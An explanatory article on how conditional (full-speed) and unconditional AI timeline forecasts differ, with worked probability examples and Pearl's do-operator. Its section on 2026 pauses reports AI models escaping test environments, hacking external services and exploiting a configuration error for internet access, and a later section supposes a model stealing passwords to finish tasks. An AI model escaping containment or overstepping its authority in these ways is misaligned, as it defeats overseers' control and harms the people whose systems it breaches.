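# Conditional and Unconditional AI Timeline Forecasts

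## The two questions a timeline forecast can answer

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all of a company's programming or matching top human experts at nearly every mental task. These forecasts come from surveys of academics, forecasting sites, researchers' models, and staff at AI companies. The public usually sees only a single year, without how unsure the forecaster is or whether the forecast allows for delays unrelated to the technology's difficulty, such as a new law, a pause agreed on by companies, a war, or a collapse of investment. Two forecasters who think alike about the technology will give different dates if only one of them allows for such delays.

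### Reading a forecast as a distribution

A full timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster divides 100% of the probability among the possible arrival dates, usually leaving some for "after 2050" or "never". The distribution is easiest to read as a cumulative curve, whose height at any date is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. If T is the arrival date, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t). It never falls, because a milestone that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2031.

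The median is the date when the curve reaches 50%. The dates when it reaches 10% and 90% give an early and a late estimate, with an 80% chance that the true date falls between them.

Some forecasters draw the curve from judgment alone. Others build a model of AI progress, run it thousands of times with different plausible inputs, and count how many runs reach the milestone by each date. Most then adjust the result by hand and call the outcome their "all-things-considered" forecast. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for instance, Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and AI companies might run short of training data.

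The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. Its forecasts make a good example because it publishes full probability distributions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives these dates for the Automated Coder, roughly an AI that could replace all of a leading AI company's programmers. All three forecasters assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

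| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

On his assumption, Lifland thinks the Automated Coder is about as likely to arrive before January 2030, his median, as after it. This does not mean that he expects it in that month, or even that year. He leaves a 10% chance that it arrives after October 2070. Halstead's median is only a year earlier than Lifland's, but his late date is twenty years earlier.

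The median also differs from the mode, the single most likely year. When a distribution has a long late tail, its median falls later than its mode. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives both figures for an older and stricter milestone, the superhuman coder, which must be as able as a company's best engineer and much faster and cheaper. One of its models gave a median of December 2028 and a mode of 2027, and another gave a median of August 2027 and a mode of 2026.

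Newspapers have compared forecasts of different kinds. In January 2026, The Independent reported in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* that the AI Futures Project now expected autonomous coding in the 2030s "rather than 2027". But 2027 had been a most likely year, while the new figure was the date the new model produced with every input set to its median. The group complained about the mismatch in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median date for AI at the level of top experts had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

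The scenario's title was not a promise either. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that nobody associated with the scenario was more than 95% sure of transformative AI within twenty years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo, who has the shortest timelines in the table above, put a 6% chance on there being no such AI even in 2050.

### Milestones, and three dates for each

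A distribution is only as clear as the event it dates. Three of the AI Futures Project's milestones matter most here.

- Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the model's stricter wording, someone puts the AI into a present-day company, gives it 5% of the company's computing power and removes every human coder. If the work then goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, the AI is an AC.
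- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A SAR can do everything an AC can. It also has the "research taste" of the top human researcher, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
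- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). This AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's test is whether it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do them all at once.

The word "could" in the last definition means that TED-AI can exist before it has replaced a single office worker. Other writers set different thresholds, and many use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for something close to TED-AI, so a reader comparing two forecasts has to compare their definitions first.

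Even with a fixed definition, people can mean different dates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains of this in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), which lists six things people have in mind when they talk about timelines, from the development of a system with some ability, through its effects on the physical world, to human extinction. For most forecasts, it is enough to distinguish when a capability first exists inside a company, when the company later releases it, and when large numbers of people and firms eventually use it.

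The wait between the internal date and the release date has usually been short. Lifland and Jurkovic wanted to forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder internally, but their data came from tests of released models, so they subtracted an estimate of how far ahead internal models would be. Their central estimate was 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. In November 2026 the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and that the recent acceleration of progress shows up only if one counts them.

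Adoption can take far longer. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He puts a 25% chance on a gap of less than three years and a 50% chance on less than ten. He compares AI to the personal computer, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has spread faster so far, and a capable enough AI could help firms install it. Most of the probability he gives to long gaps comes from regulation, which could slow adoption.

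Alexander's median for the capability itself is 2034. Adding his ten years puts the date for AI doing half of knowledge work around 2044, though only roughly, because medians do not add exactly. Someone who quotes 2034 and someone who quotes the mid-2040s could therefore both be reporting his view correctly.

The distinction also matters for slowdowns. A rule against using AI in some profession delays adoption there, but the AI may already exist, and the rule won't necessarily delay the next one. A halt to training delays the internal date, and the later dates with it. AC, SAR and TED-AI are all capability milestones, so the internal date is the relevant one for them.

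### With and without the condition

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose a driver sets out for work at nine o'clock on 100 mornings. On 40 of them the road is clear, and she arrives by 9:45 on 36 of those. On the other 60 she meets traffic and arrives by 9:45 only 12 times. Her chance of arriving by 9:45 if there is no traffic is 36 out of 40, or 90%. Her chance of arriving by 9:45 on any given morning is 48 out of 100. In general

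P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

where the upright bar means "given". Here that is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90. Both of her figures are correct, and they come from the same road and the same driver. But a colleague who has to decide when to start the meeting needs the 48%, or else needs the 90% together with the chance of traffic.

A timeline forecaster faces the same choice between two questions:

1. When will the milestone appear in the world? The answer is an unconditional forecast, P(T ≤ t). The forecaster has to weigh every possible cause of delay by its probability, including laws, pauses, wars and recessions.
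2. When would the milestone appear if development went as fast as is technically feasible? The answer is a full-speed forecast, P(T ≤ t | full speed). The forecaster still has to judge how hard the research is, but needs no opinion on how likely full speed is.

A forecast labeled "all-things-considered" can be of either kind. The August 2026 dates in the table above have that label, and they are full-speed forecasts, because the forecasters adjusted for flaws in their model but not for the chance of a slowdown.

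Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Tomas, both give 2028 as the date of the Automated Coder (AC), meaning a 50% chance that it arrives by the end of that year. Ruth assumes full speed. Tomas is forecasting the actual date, and he sees a 40% chance of a slowdown that would delay AC beyond 2028. His entire 50% must therefore fall within the 60% chance of no slowdown, which makes his full-speed probability 0.50 / 0.60, or 83%. Ruth's is 50%, so they disagree sharply about the engineering even though they gave the same year.

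Suppose Ruth wins that argument, so Tomas adopts her full-speed curve but keeps his 40% chance of a slowdown. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a slowdown would delay AC by exactly three years and is equally likely whether the engineering proves easy or hard.

| AC by the end of | Ruth: full speed | Same curve, three years later | Tomas: 60% full speed, 40% delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 0% | 18% |
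| 2028 | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| 2029 | 65% | 0% | 39% |
| 2030 | 75% | 30% | 57% |
| 2031 | 80% | 50% | 68% |

Ruth still forecasts the end of 2028, while Tomas's probability passes 50% in about August 2030. They now agree on everything technical, and Ruth may well accept his 40% too, but she has left it out of her date. Someone who heard only their dates would think they disagree now and that they agreed before, when in fact they disagreed.

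The gap between their medians depends on how likely Tomas thinks a slowdown is. His curve is a weighted average of Ruth's curve and the delayed one, so the higher he puts the chance of a slowdown, the longer his curve takes to reach 50%. If he put it at 10%, his median would be May 2029, less than five months after Ruth's, and neither forecast would mislead anyone much if it left the assumption unstated. If he put it at 80%, his median would be August 2031.

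Forecasters who expect fast progress have lately been trying to make a deliberate slowdown more likely. Mowshowitz notes that AI companies or governments may act together to pace or pause development, which would lengthen timelines. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues predicted that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and in the same post they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. These positions are compatible because the 2027 date assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If their call succeeds, SAR will probably arrive later than 2027, but they could still have been right about how fast the engineering would have gone without a slowdown.

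## What counts as a non-technical slowdown

A full-speed forecast ignores delays that have nothing to do with how hard the technology is. A law against training large models clearly causes such a delay, while a failed experiment is part of the difficulty of the research. Other delays are harder to classify. For example, a company may stop training for two weeks to repair its security, or run short of electricity because a state has stopped connecting data centers to the grid. Whether a forecaster should count these delays depends on the forecast's exact condition, and "full speed" could mean at least four different things.

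### Four versions of the condition

1. Maximum effort. Development goes as fast as anyone could make it go, for instance through a crash program in which a government supplies all the money, electricity and staff that the project can use.
2. Commercial incentives. AI companies do whatever serves their business, under the laws in force when the forecaster writes.
3. No new government intervention. No government passes a law or signs a treaty that holds AI development back, but companies may still slow down by themselves.
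4. No substantial deliberate slowdown. Neither companies nor governments choose to slow AI development by much. Wars and recessions can still happen.

The AI Futures Project seems to use "as fast as is technically feasible" to mean something weaker than its literal sense of maximum effort. When Lifland and colleagues adopted the phrase in August 2026, their example was a world without government intervention to slow AI, and in November they wrote "no substantial deliberate slowdown" instead. Their forecasts also don't assume a crash program. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected progress to slow because computing power for training and the human workforce would grow more slowly. Someone forecasting maximum effort would have to consider how much more computing power and labor a determined government could buy.

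The version of "no new government intervention" in the list rules out only interventions that slow AI development. If it also ruled out ones that speed it up, such as a crash program, it would exclude some of the fastest possible scenarios and push the forecast later.

War shows how far apart the versions can be. Suppose a war cuts off the supply of advanced chips. A forecaster who assumes maximum effort can ignore that possibility, because development would no longer be going as fast as it could. One who assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown has to count it, because nobody started the war to slow down AI. (War can also speed a technology up, as the Second World War did with the atomic bomb.)

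The versions can give different dates even when one person makes all the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AI companies would reach some milestone at the end of 2028 if nothing interfered, and that a crash program would reach it in April 2028. She sees three possible disturbances to the companies' work, independent of one another and each long enough to push the milestone past 2028:

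- a 20% chance of a war that cuts chip supplies
- a 30% chance that the companies agree on a voluntary pause
- a 40% chance that a government freezes new grid connections for data centers, to protect households from blackouts.

| Condition | Disturbances she has to count | Chance of the milestone by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum effort | none | 100% |
| Commercial incentives | war | 80% |
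| No new government intervention | war, pause | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% |
| No substantial deliberate slowdown | war, grid freeze | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% |
| None (unconditional) | all three | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 34% |

Her median is April 2028 if she assumes maximum effort, and the end of 2028 if she assumes commercial incentives or no new government intervention. It falls after 2028 if she rules out only a substantial deliberate slowdown, because the grid freeze slows AI unintentionally.

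### Sorting the causes of delay

The next table applies the four versions to the main causes of delay. "Count" means the forecaster must weight the delay by its probability, and "ignore" means the condition rules the delay out.

| Cause of delay | Maximum effort | Commercial incentives | No new government intervention | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research difficulty | count | count | count | count |
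| Shortage of training data | count | count | count | count |
| Shortage of chips or power | count physical limits only | count | count | count |
| Shortage of capital | ignore | count | count | count |
| Commercial choice | ignore | count | count | count |
| Safety work | count if the AI needs it to do the job | count if it pays | count | ignore if it is a substantial, chosen delay |
| Voluntary pause | ignore | ignore unless it pays | count | ignore if substantial |
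| New regulation | ignore | ignore | ignore | ignore if substantial and meant to slow AI |
| Treaty to slow AI | ignore | ignore | ignore | ignore if substantial |
| War | ignore | count | count | count |
| Recession | ignore | count | count | count |

Research difficulty and a shortage of data are technical causes under every version. Regulation, treaties, voluntary pauses, wars and recessions are non-technical, but the forecaster must still account for some of them under every version except maximum effort.

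A shortage of chips or power can be a technical or a non-technical slowdown, depending on its cause. If memory chips run short because manufacturers cannot build factories fast enough, it makes sense to call the delay technical. Factories and power stations take time to build even when everyone wants them, and a forecaster who extrapolates the growth of computing power has already allowed for some of that. A delay caused by a blockade is non-technical, even if it leaves the AI company equally short of chips.

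Slowdowns caused by commercial choices are easy to overlook because nobody announces them. A company with a fixed number of chips can use them to train its next model or to serve paying customers, and the next model comes later if it serves the customers. A crash program with no customers would not face that choice, so a forecast that assumes maximum effort should give an earlier date than one based on how companies behave.

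### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.)

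OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives a second reason for slowing down. Early evidence suggested that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading AI company holding back a model specifically over such concerns. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout the second half of August, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

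The next pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23, when it said it had barred internet access.

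Anthropic slowed down without an accident. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to projects that include alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, and it has suspended the general release of new frontier models, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new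 AI model* (2026).

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the clearest deliberate slowdown of these cases, because the company chose to start later even though nothing had broken. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the industry to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". OpenAI's September pause is more like a factory shutting a production line after an accident until it is repaired. The August pause was partly deliberate, since OpenAI was repairing its systems but also holding back its largest run until it had more evidence that its models were aligned.

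It is less clear whether Anthropic's delay went against its commercial incentives. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that the delay was good for business. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic chose only 14, which UNN attributes to commercial pressure against waiting, from competition and from investors who want new models quickly. If a company will accept a six-week delay to reassure customers and investors, a forecast based on commercial incentives should count such delays.

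Outsiders also cannot verify much of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its stock-market filing of October 26. Tech Trenches accepts that some part of the schedule moved, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

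The 14-day rule can delay AC, SAR and TED-AI because it keeps each new model out of the research that would produce the next one. Suspending a public release does not by itself delay these milestones, which depend on what exists inside a company.

Some safety work slows development without pausing anything. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the company had a fixed number of chips for running them, it would get about a sixth less done, because work that used to take 100 chips would take 120. This overhead has no end date, and forecasters who look only for announced pauses will miss it.

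### How large is "substantial"

A condition against slowing down becomes very strict if it omits the word "substantial". Mowshowitz says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if SAR or something close to it had not arrived by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down". He presumably did not mean this literally, because OpenAI had already paused twice by the time he wrote it in November, so the condition would already have failed.

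But people measure "substantial" in different ways. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling his delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring how much of its lead Anthropic might lose, whereas a timeline forecaster needs to know how much later the milestone will arrive.

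On that measure, Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project's modeling estimates a median delay of only two or three days for dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so the run can presumably start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

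A shorter wait can cause more delay if it recurs. Lifland estimates that the 14-day rule would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four if it were in force throughout the period when AI increasingly takes over AI research. Each new model would have to wait before it could help improve its successors, so the delays add up. If a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. These estimates are all medians of wide distributions.

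Whether a delay is substantial also depends on the forecast. Kokotajlo's August forecast for AC has more than three years between its 10% and 90% dates, so a three-day delay would be imperceptible and a two-month delay would make little difference. But a two-month delay could determine whether SAR arrives in 2027, the year Lifland and colleagues predicted in November.

A pause at one company delays the milestone only until a rival gets there. Suppose Company A would reach SAR in September 2027 and Company B in November. If A pauses for six months, its date moves to March 2028, but SAR still arrives in November 2027, two months later than it would have without the pause. This assumes that B doesn't change its pace in response. If Amodei is right about how close the companies are, a pause by one American company could delay a milestone by a few months at most. He also says that American companies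 are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so Chinese competition would similarly limit the delay from a pause by all the American companies.

A treaty that included every leading developer would have no such limit. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably international coordination. If he is right, no company can produce the deliberate slowdowns that matter most to a forecast on its own.

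### A capable model that exceeds its authority

The hardest delay to classify is one in which the AI can do the work but does not stay within its authorized scope. Suppose a company trains a model that writes software better than the company's engineers. In tests, though, the model keeps taking unauthorized actions. When asked to repair one program, it sometimes takes passwords from another team's system because that is the quickest way to finish. The company shelves the model and spends nine months correcting this behavior. Those nine months could be classed as a technical delay or as the company's choice.

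One can argue that it is technical because trustworthiness is part of doing the job. A company would not replace its programmers with an AI that it had to watch all the time, just as it would not replace its bookkeeper with a brilliant one who sometimes stole from it. Brendan Halstead made a related point in the August update, where he thought it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" would be the bottleneck for AC, meaning roughly how sound the AI's judgments are and whether it does what people intend.

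Halstead thought this might not change the forecast. The August model relied most heavily on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. AI's bad judgment and misbehavior have already reduced that speedup, so the trend should already include their effect. But he worried that alignment and narrow technical skill might be complements, so that more of one is worth little without more of the other. If alignment improves more slowly than technical skill, coding uplift could grow more slowly than the trend predicts once alignment becomes the scarcer of the two.

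As an extreme example, suppose an AI's usefulness equals the lower of its skill and alignment scores, and that skill doubles every year while alignment grows by 20%.

| Year | Technical skill | Alignment | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 29 | 29 |
| 4 | 80 | 35 | 35 |

Extrapolating from the first two years gives a usefulness of 80 in year 4, but usefulness reaches only 35. This delay is technical under every version of the condition, because even a crash program with no interest in safety could not get useful work out of the model any sooner.

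There is also a good argument that shelving the model is a choice. The model exists, and another company might use it as it is. OpenAI says that it will slow or stop when going ahead "would pose an unacceptable safety risk", and companies can judge differently how much risk is acceptable. Misbehavior also doesn't always make an AI less productive. Stealing the password, for example, gets the program repaired sooner. Lifland and colleagues warned in November against using a misaligned SAR to improve AI further, so they use the term to include AIs that aren't aligned.

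The best test, I would suggest to any forecaster, is whether a developer who cared only about reaching the milestone would also have waited.

 

This test divides the shelved model's nine months in two. Suppose the model oversteps its authority in 1 of every 50 tasks, and engineers lose more time checking and undoing its work than they gain from it. Even a developer with no interest in safety would want to fix that. Suppose also that the model becomes a net gain, and good enough to replace the human programmers, once the rate falls below 1 in 1,000, which takes five months. The company's safety rules require a rate below 1 in 100,000, which takes another four. Only those last four months are a non-technical slowdown, because the company chose to keep working on the model after it was good enough to use. In a real company the division would be a rough estimate, because the same work often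 makes a model both more useful and safer.

It makes sense to call those four months a deliberate slowdown, because the company accepted the delay for the sake of safety. The company did not want slower AI for its own sake, but the same is true of almost everyone who proposes a pause, so a condition that excluded only delays wanted for their own sake would exclude almost nothing. Much of OpenAI's September pause was probably deliberate too, even though an accident started it. A developer who cared only about speed could have corrected the configuration error and carried on without spending days looking for other ways out.

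The four months may not delay AC. The stricter definition of AC requires only that the AI could replace the human coders, so the model meets it after five months, even while shelved. The looser definition depends on what the company would prefer, and a company that follows its own safety rules might not prefer the AI to its human engineers until the ninth month.

SAR is different, because the shelved model could have spent those four months helping with research toward it. A forecaster who assumes maximum effort should ignore the resulting delay to SAR, and one who assumes no new government intervention should count it. One who assumes commercial incentives should count it to the extent that customers would refuse to buy an AI that might break into their systems. One who assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" should ignore the delay if it is large enough to matter, which also depends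 on how close the nearest rival is.

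## How the two kinds of forecast are related

A forecaster can turn a full-speed forecast into an unconditional one by adding a forecast of slowdowns: how likely they are, when they would begin, and how long they would delay the milestone. The calculation is simple if a slowdown is equally likely whether the engineering proves easy or hard. But a slowdown is probably more likely if the engineering is easy, because people have more reason to slow AI down when it is advancing quickly. In that case, "if there is no slowdown" could refer only to the scenarios where no slowdown happens, or to every scenario with any slowdown removed, and the two readings give different dates.

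### Adding up the scenarios

Start with a list of slowdown scenarios, including "no slowdown", written so that exactly one of them will happen. The chance that the milestone arrives by date t is

P(T ≤ t) = Σ P(s) × P(T ≤ t | s),

where s is a scenario and Σ means adding up over all the scenarios. This rule is the law of total probability, and Tomas's weighted average of two curves was a simple case of it.

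As an invented example, suppose that at full speed a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, 25% in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 20% later. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance of no slowdown, a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays the milestone by two years, and a 15% chance of one that delays it by ten. Assume for now that the slowdown chances don't depend on the full-speed date. Then, with a two-year delay, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 equals the full-speed chance of arrival by the end of 2028, which is 55%.

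| By the end of | Full speed | From no slowdown (60%) | From two-year delay (25%) | From ten-year delay (15%) | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| 2028 | 55% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 2029 | 70% | 42% | 7.5% | 0% | 49.5% |
| 2030 | 80% | 48% | 13.75% | 0% | 61.75% |

For example, the last row is 0.60 × 80% + 0.25 × 55% + 0.15 × 0% = 61.75%. The median moves from 2028 to 2030. If arrivals fall evenly within each year, it moves from October 2028 to January 2030, a shift of about 15 months.

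The list of scenarios has to match the condition behind the full-speed curve. If that curve is conditional only on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", it already includes the possibility of war, so adding a war scenario to the list would count that possibility twice.

### Slowdowns that begin too late

The example assumed that a slowdown could always begin before the milestone arrived. But a law passed in 2029 cannot delay a milestone reached in 2028. Suppose the chances and lengths of the slowdowns stay the same, but none can begin before January 2028, perhaps because governments need that long to agree on one. A milestone that would have arrived in 2027 without a slowdown would then still arrive in 2027.

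| By the end of | Full speed | Slowdown can begin at once | Slowdown can begin only from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 18% | 30% |
| 2028 | 55% | 33% | 45% |
| 2029 | 70% | 49.5% | 54% |
| 2030 | 80% | 61.75% | 66.25% |

The unconditional median is now July 2029 instead of January 2030. If the slowdown could begin only after the milestone, the conditional and unconditional curves would be identical.

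This could easily happen with an early milestone. Suppose that at full speed AC would arrive in 2028 and TED-AI in 2029, and that nothing short of AC would alarm governments enough to act. If governments respond to AC with a three-year halt, AC still arrives in 2028, but TED-AI arrives in 2032. A forecaster could therefore use the same model to publish a date for AC that was right both conditionally and unconditionally, and a date for TED-AI that was right only if development continued at full speed.

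### Learning that there was no slowdown, and supposing there is none

So far the slowdown has been equally likely in every case. Now suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world, fast and slow. In a fast world, AI research is easy, and without a slowdown the milestone has a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. In a slow world, that chance is 20%. Fast progress frightens people, so the chance of a slowdown is 60% in a fast world and 10% in a slow one. Any slowdown delays the milestone past 2028.

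Out of 100 such worlds:

| | Fast | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Worlds with a slowdown | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Worlds without a slowdown | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Worlds without a slowdown where the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 | 18 | 9 | 27 |

Someone who learns only that no slowdown occurred knows she is in one of the 65 worlds without one. Of these, 20 are fast, so the chance that hers is fast drops from 50% to 31%, because a fast world would probably have had a slowdown. The chance that the milestone arrived by the end of 2028 is 27 out of 65, or 42%.

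Supposing that nobody imposes a slowdown, by contrast, means imagining all 100 worlds without one, including the 30 fast worlds where people would in fact have stepped in. Half the worlds are still fast. The milestone arrives by the end of 2028 in 45 fast worlds and 10 slow ones, so its chance is 55%.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this difference. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that statistics on symptoms and diseases cannot show whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. He needed an extra symbol to write down that question. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y when one finds that X is true, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when somebody makes X true. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) explains the two expressions with the standard example of a barometer. A low reading is a good sign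 that it will rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather.

Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines the "do" operation as surgery on a model. Delete whatever normally determines X, put a fixed value in its place, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Here the modeler deletes the rule that makes slowdowns likelier in fast worlds and writes in "no slowdown". She doesn't touch the mix of fast and slow worlds, because slowdowns don't determine how hard the research is. With w standing for the kind of world, the two calculations are:

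- Learning: P(T ≤ t | no slowdown) = Σ P(w | no slowdown) × P(T ≤ t | w, no slowdown) = 0.31 × 90% + 0.69 × 20% = 42%.
- Supposing: P(T ≤ t | do(no slowdown)) = Σ P(w) × P(T ≤ t | w, no slowdown) = 0.50 × 90% + 0.50 × 20% = 55%.

They differ only in the weights on the two kinds of world. (The formula for supposing works here because the kind of world is the only thing in the example that affects both the slowdown and the arrival date.)

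The gap can be as large as probabilities allow. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for the extreme case, in which one hidden cause completely determines both events. Observing one event then makes the other certain, while forcing one to happen leaves the other's probability unchanged.

### Why a full-speed forecast has to mean supposing

The 42% depends on politics. Suppose governments become more determined, and the chance of a slowdown in a fast world rises from 60% to 90%. Only 5 fast worlds then avoid a slowdown, while the number of slow worlds that avoid one stays at 45. Someone who learned that there had been no slowdown would then put the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 at 27%, down from 42%. Someone who only supposed that there was no slowdown would still put it at 55%, because the engineering is no harder than before. A forecast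 of how soon the technology could arrive shouldn't get longer because Congress has become more willing to stop it.

The AI Futures Project chose full speed because it considered such a forecast more informative than one that tries to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. A forecaster can leave those likelihoods out only by supposing that no slowdown occurs, because conditioning on learning that none occurred requires estimating them separately for each kind of world. I think the group must therefore mean supposing, though its wording ("conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible") would fit either. Strictly, a full-speed forecast is P(T ≤ t | do(full speed)), and the ordinary conditional probability P(T ≤ t | full speed) can safely replace it only when slowdowns are equally likely in fast and slow worlds.

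A simulation of AI progress that leaves out slowdowns automatically produces the right kind of number, because even its fastest runs continue at full speed. To get the other kind, a programmer would have to simulate slowdowns and then discard every run that had one. Human judgment is less reliable here, because a forecaster who imagines reaching 2030 without a slowdown may well conclude that AI can't have become very alarming by then, and move her date later without noticing why.

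The distinction also limits what readers can infer from a published unconditional forecast. In the example, the unconditional chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is 27%. Dividing it by the 65% chance of no slowdown gives 42%, not the full-speed 55%. The 83% derived earlier from Tomas's forecast has the same weakness. If he thinks slowdowns are likelier in fast worlds, his full-speed probability is higher than 83%. Multiplying the full-speed 55% by 65% also gives the wrong unconditional chance, 36% instead of 27%. The law of total probability still holds, but the correct probability to use for the no-slowdown scenario is 42%.

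Some slowdowns are more likely in a slow world. For example, investors are more likely to abandon AI if progress disappoints them. Suppose the chance of a collapse in investment is 5% in a fast world and 30% in a slow one. Learning that no collapse occurred then raises the chance of the fast world from 50% to 58%, which gives an earlier date for the milestone than merely supposing that there is no collapse. The direction of the error therefore depends on which delays the condition excludes. The AI Futures Project's condition is mainly about deliberate slowdowns, for which learning usually gives the later date.

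If 2028 ends without a slowdown, however, that is evidence that AI is developing slowly, and a full-speed forecast published in January 2029 should take it into account. AI's actual progress up to then would be much better evidence. The mistake is to update in the same way when the absence of a slowdown has only been assumed, not observed.

### What conditional prediction markets measure

A conditional prediction market might be able to supply full-speed forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. A conditional market also refunds everyone if a stated condition isn't met. For example, a contract could pay $1 if the milestone arrives by the end of 2028, but refund the buyers if there is a slowdown.

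But the price would be about 42 cents, even if every trader agreed that the full-speed chance was 55%. Suppose a trader buys one contract at 55 cents in each of the 100 worlds. She gets a refund in 35 of them. In the other 65, she spends a total of $35.75 and collects $27. The market most often cancels her bet in fast worlds, where she would have won most often. A forecasting site creates the same incentive if it asks for a date "if there is no slowdown" and voids the question if one happens.

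Anders_H, a LessWrong user, described this flaw in conditional markets in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. The example is an imaginary election in which the choice of president doesn't affect the risk of a nuclear attack. The risk was 1/3 in the cases where Hillary Clinton won and 1/4 in those where Jeb Bush won, so a conditional market would have wrongly favored Bush.

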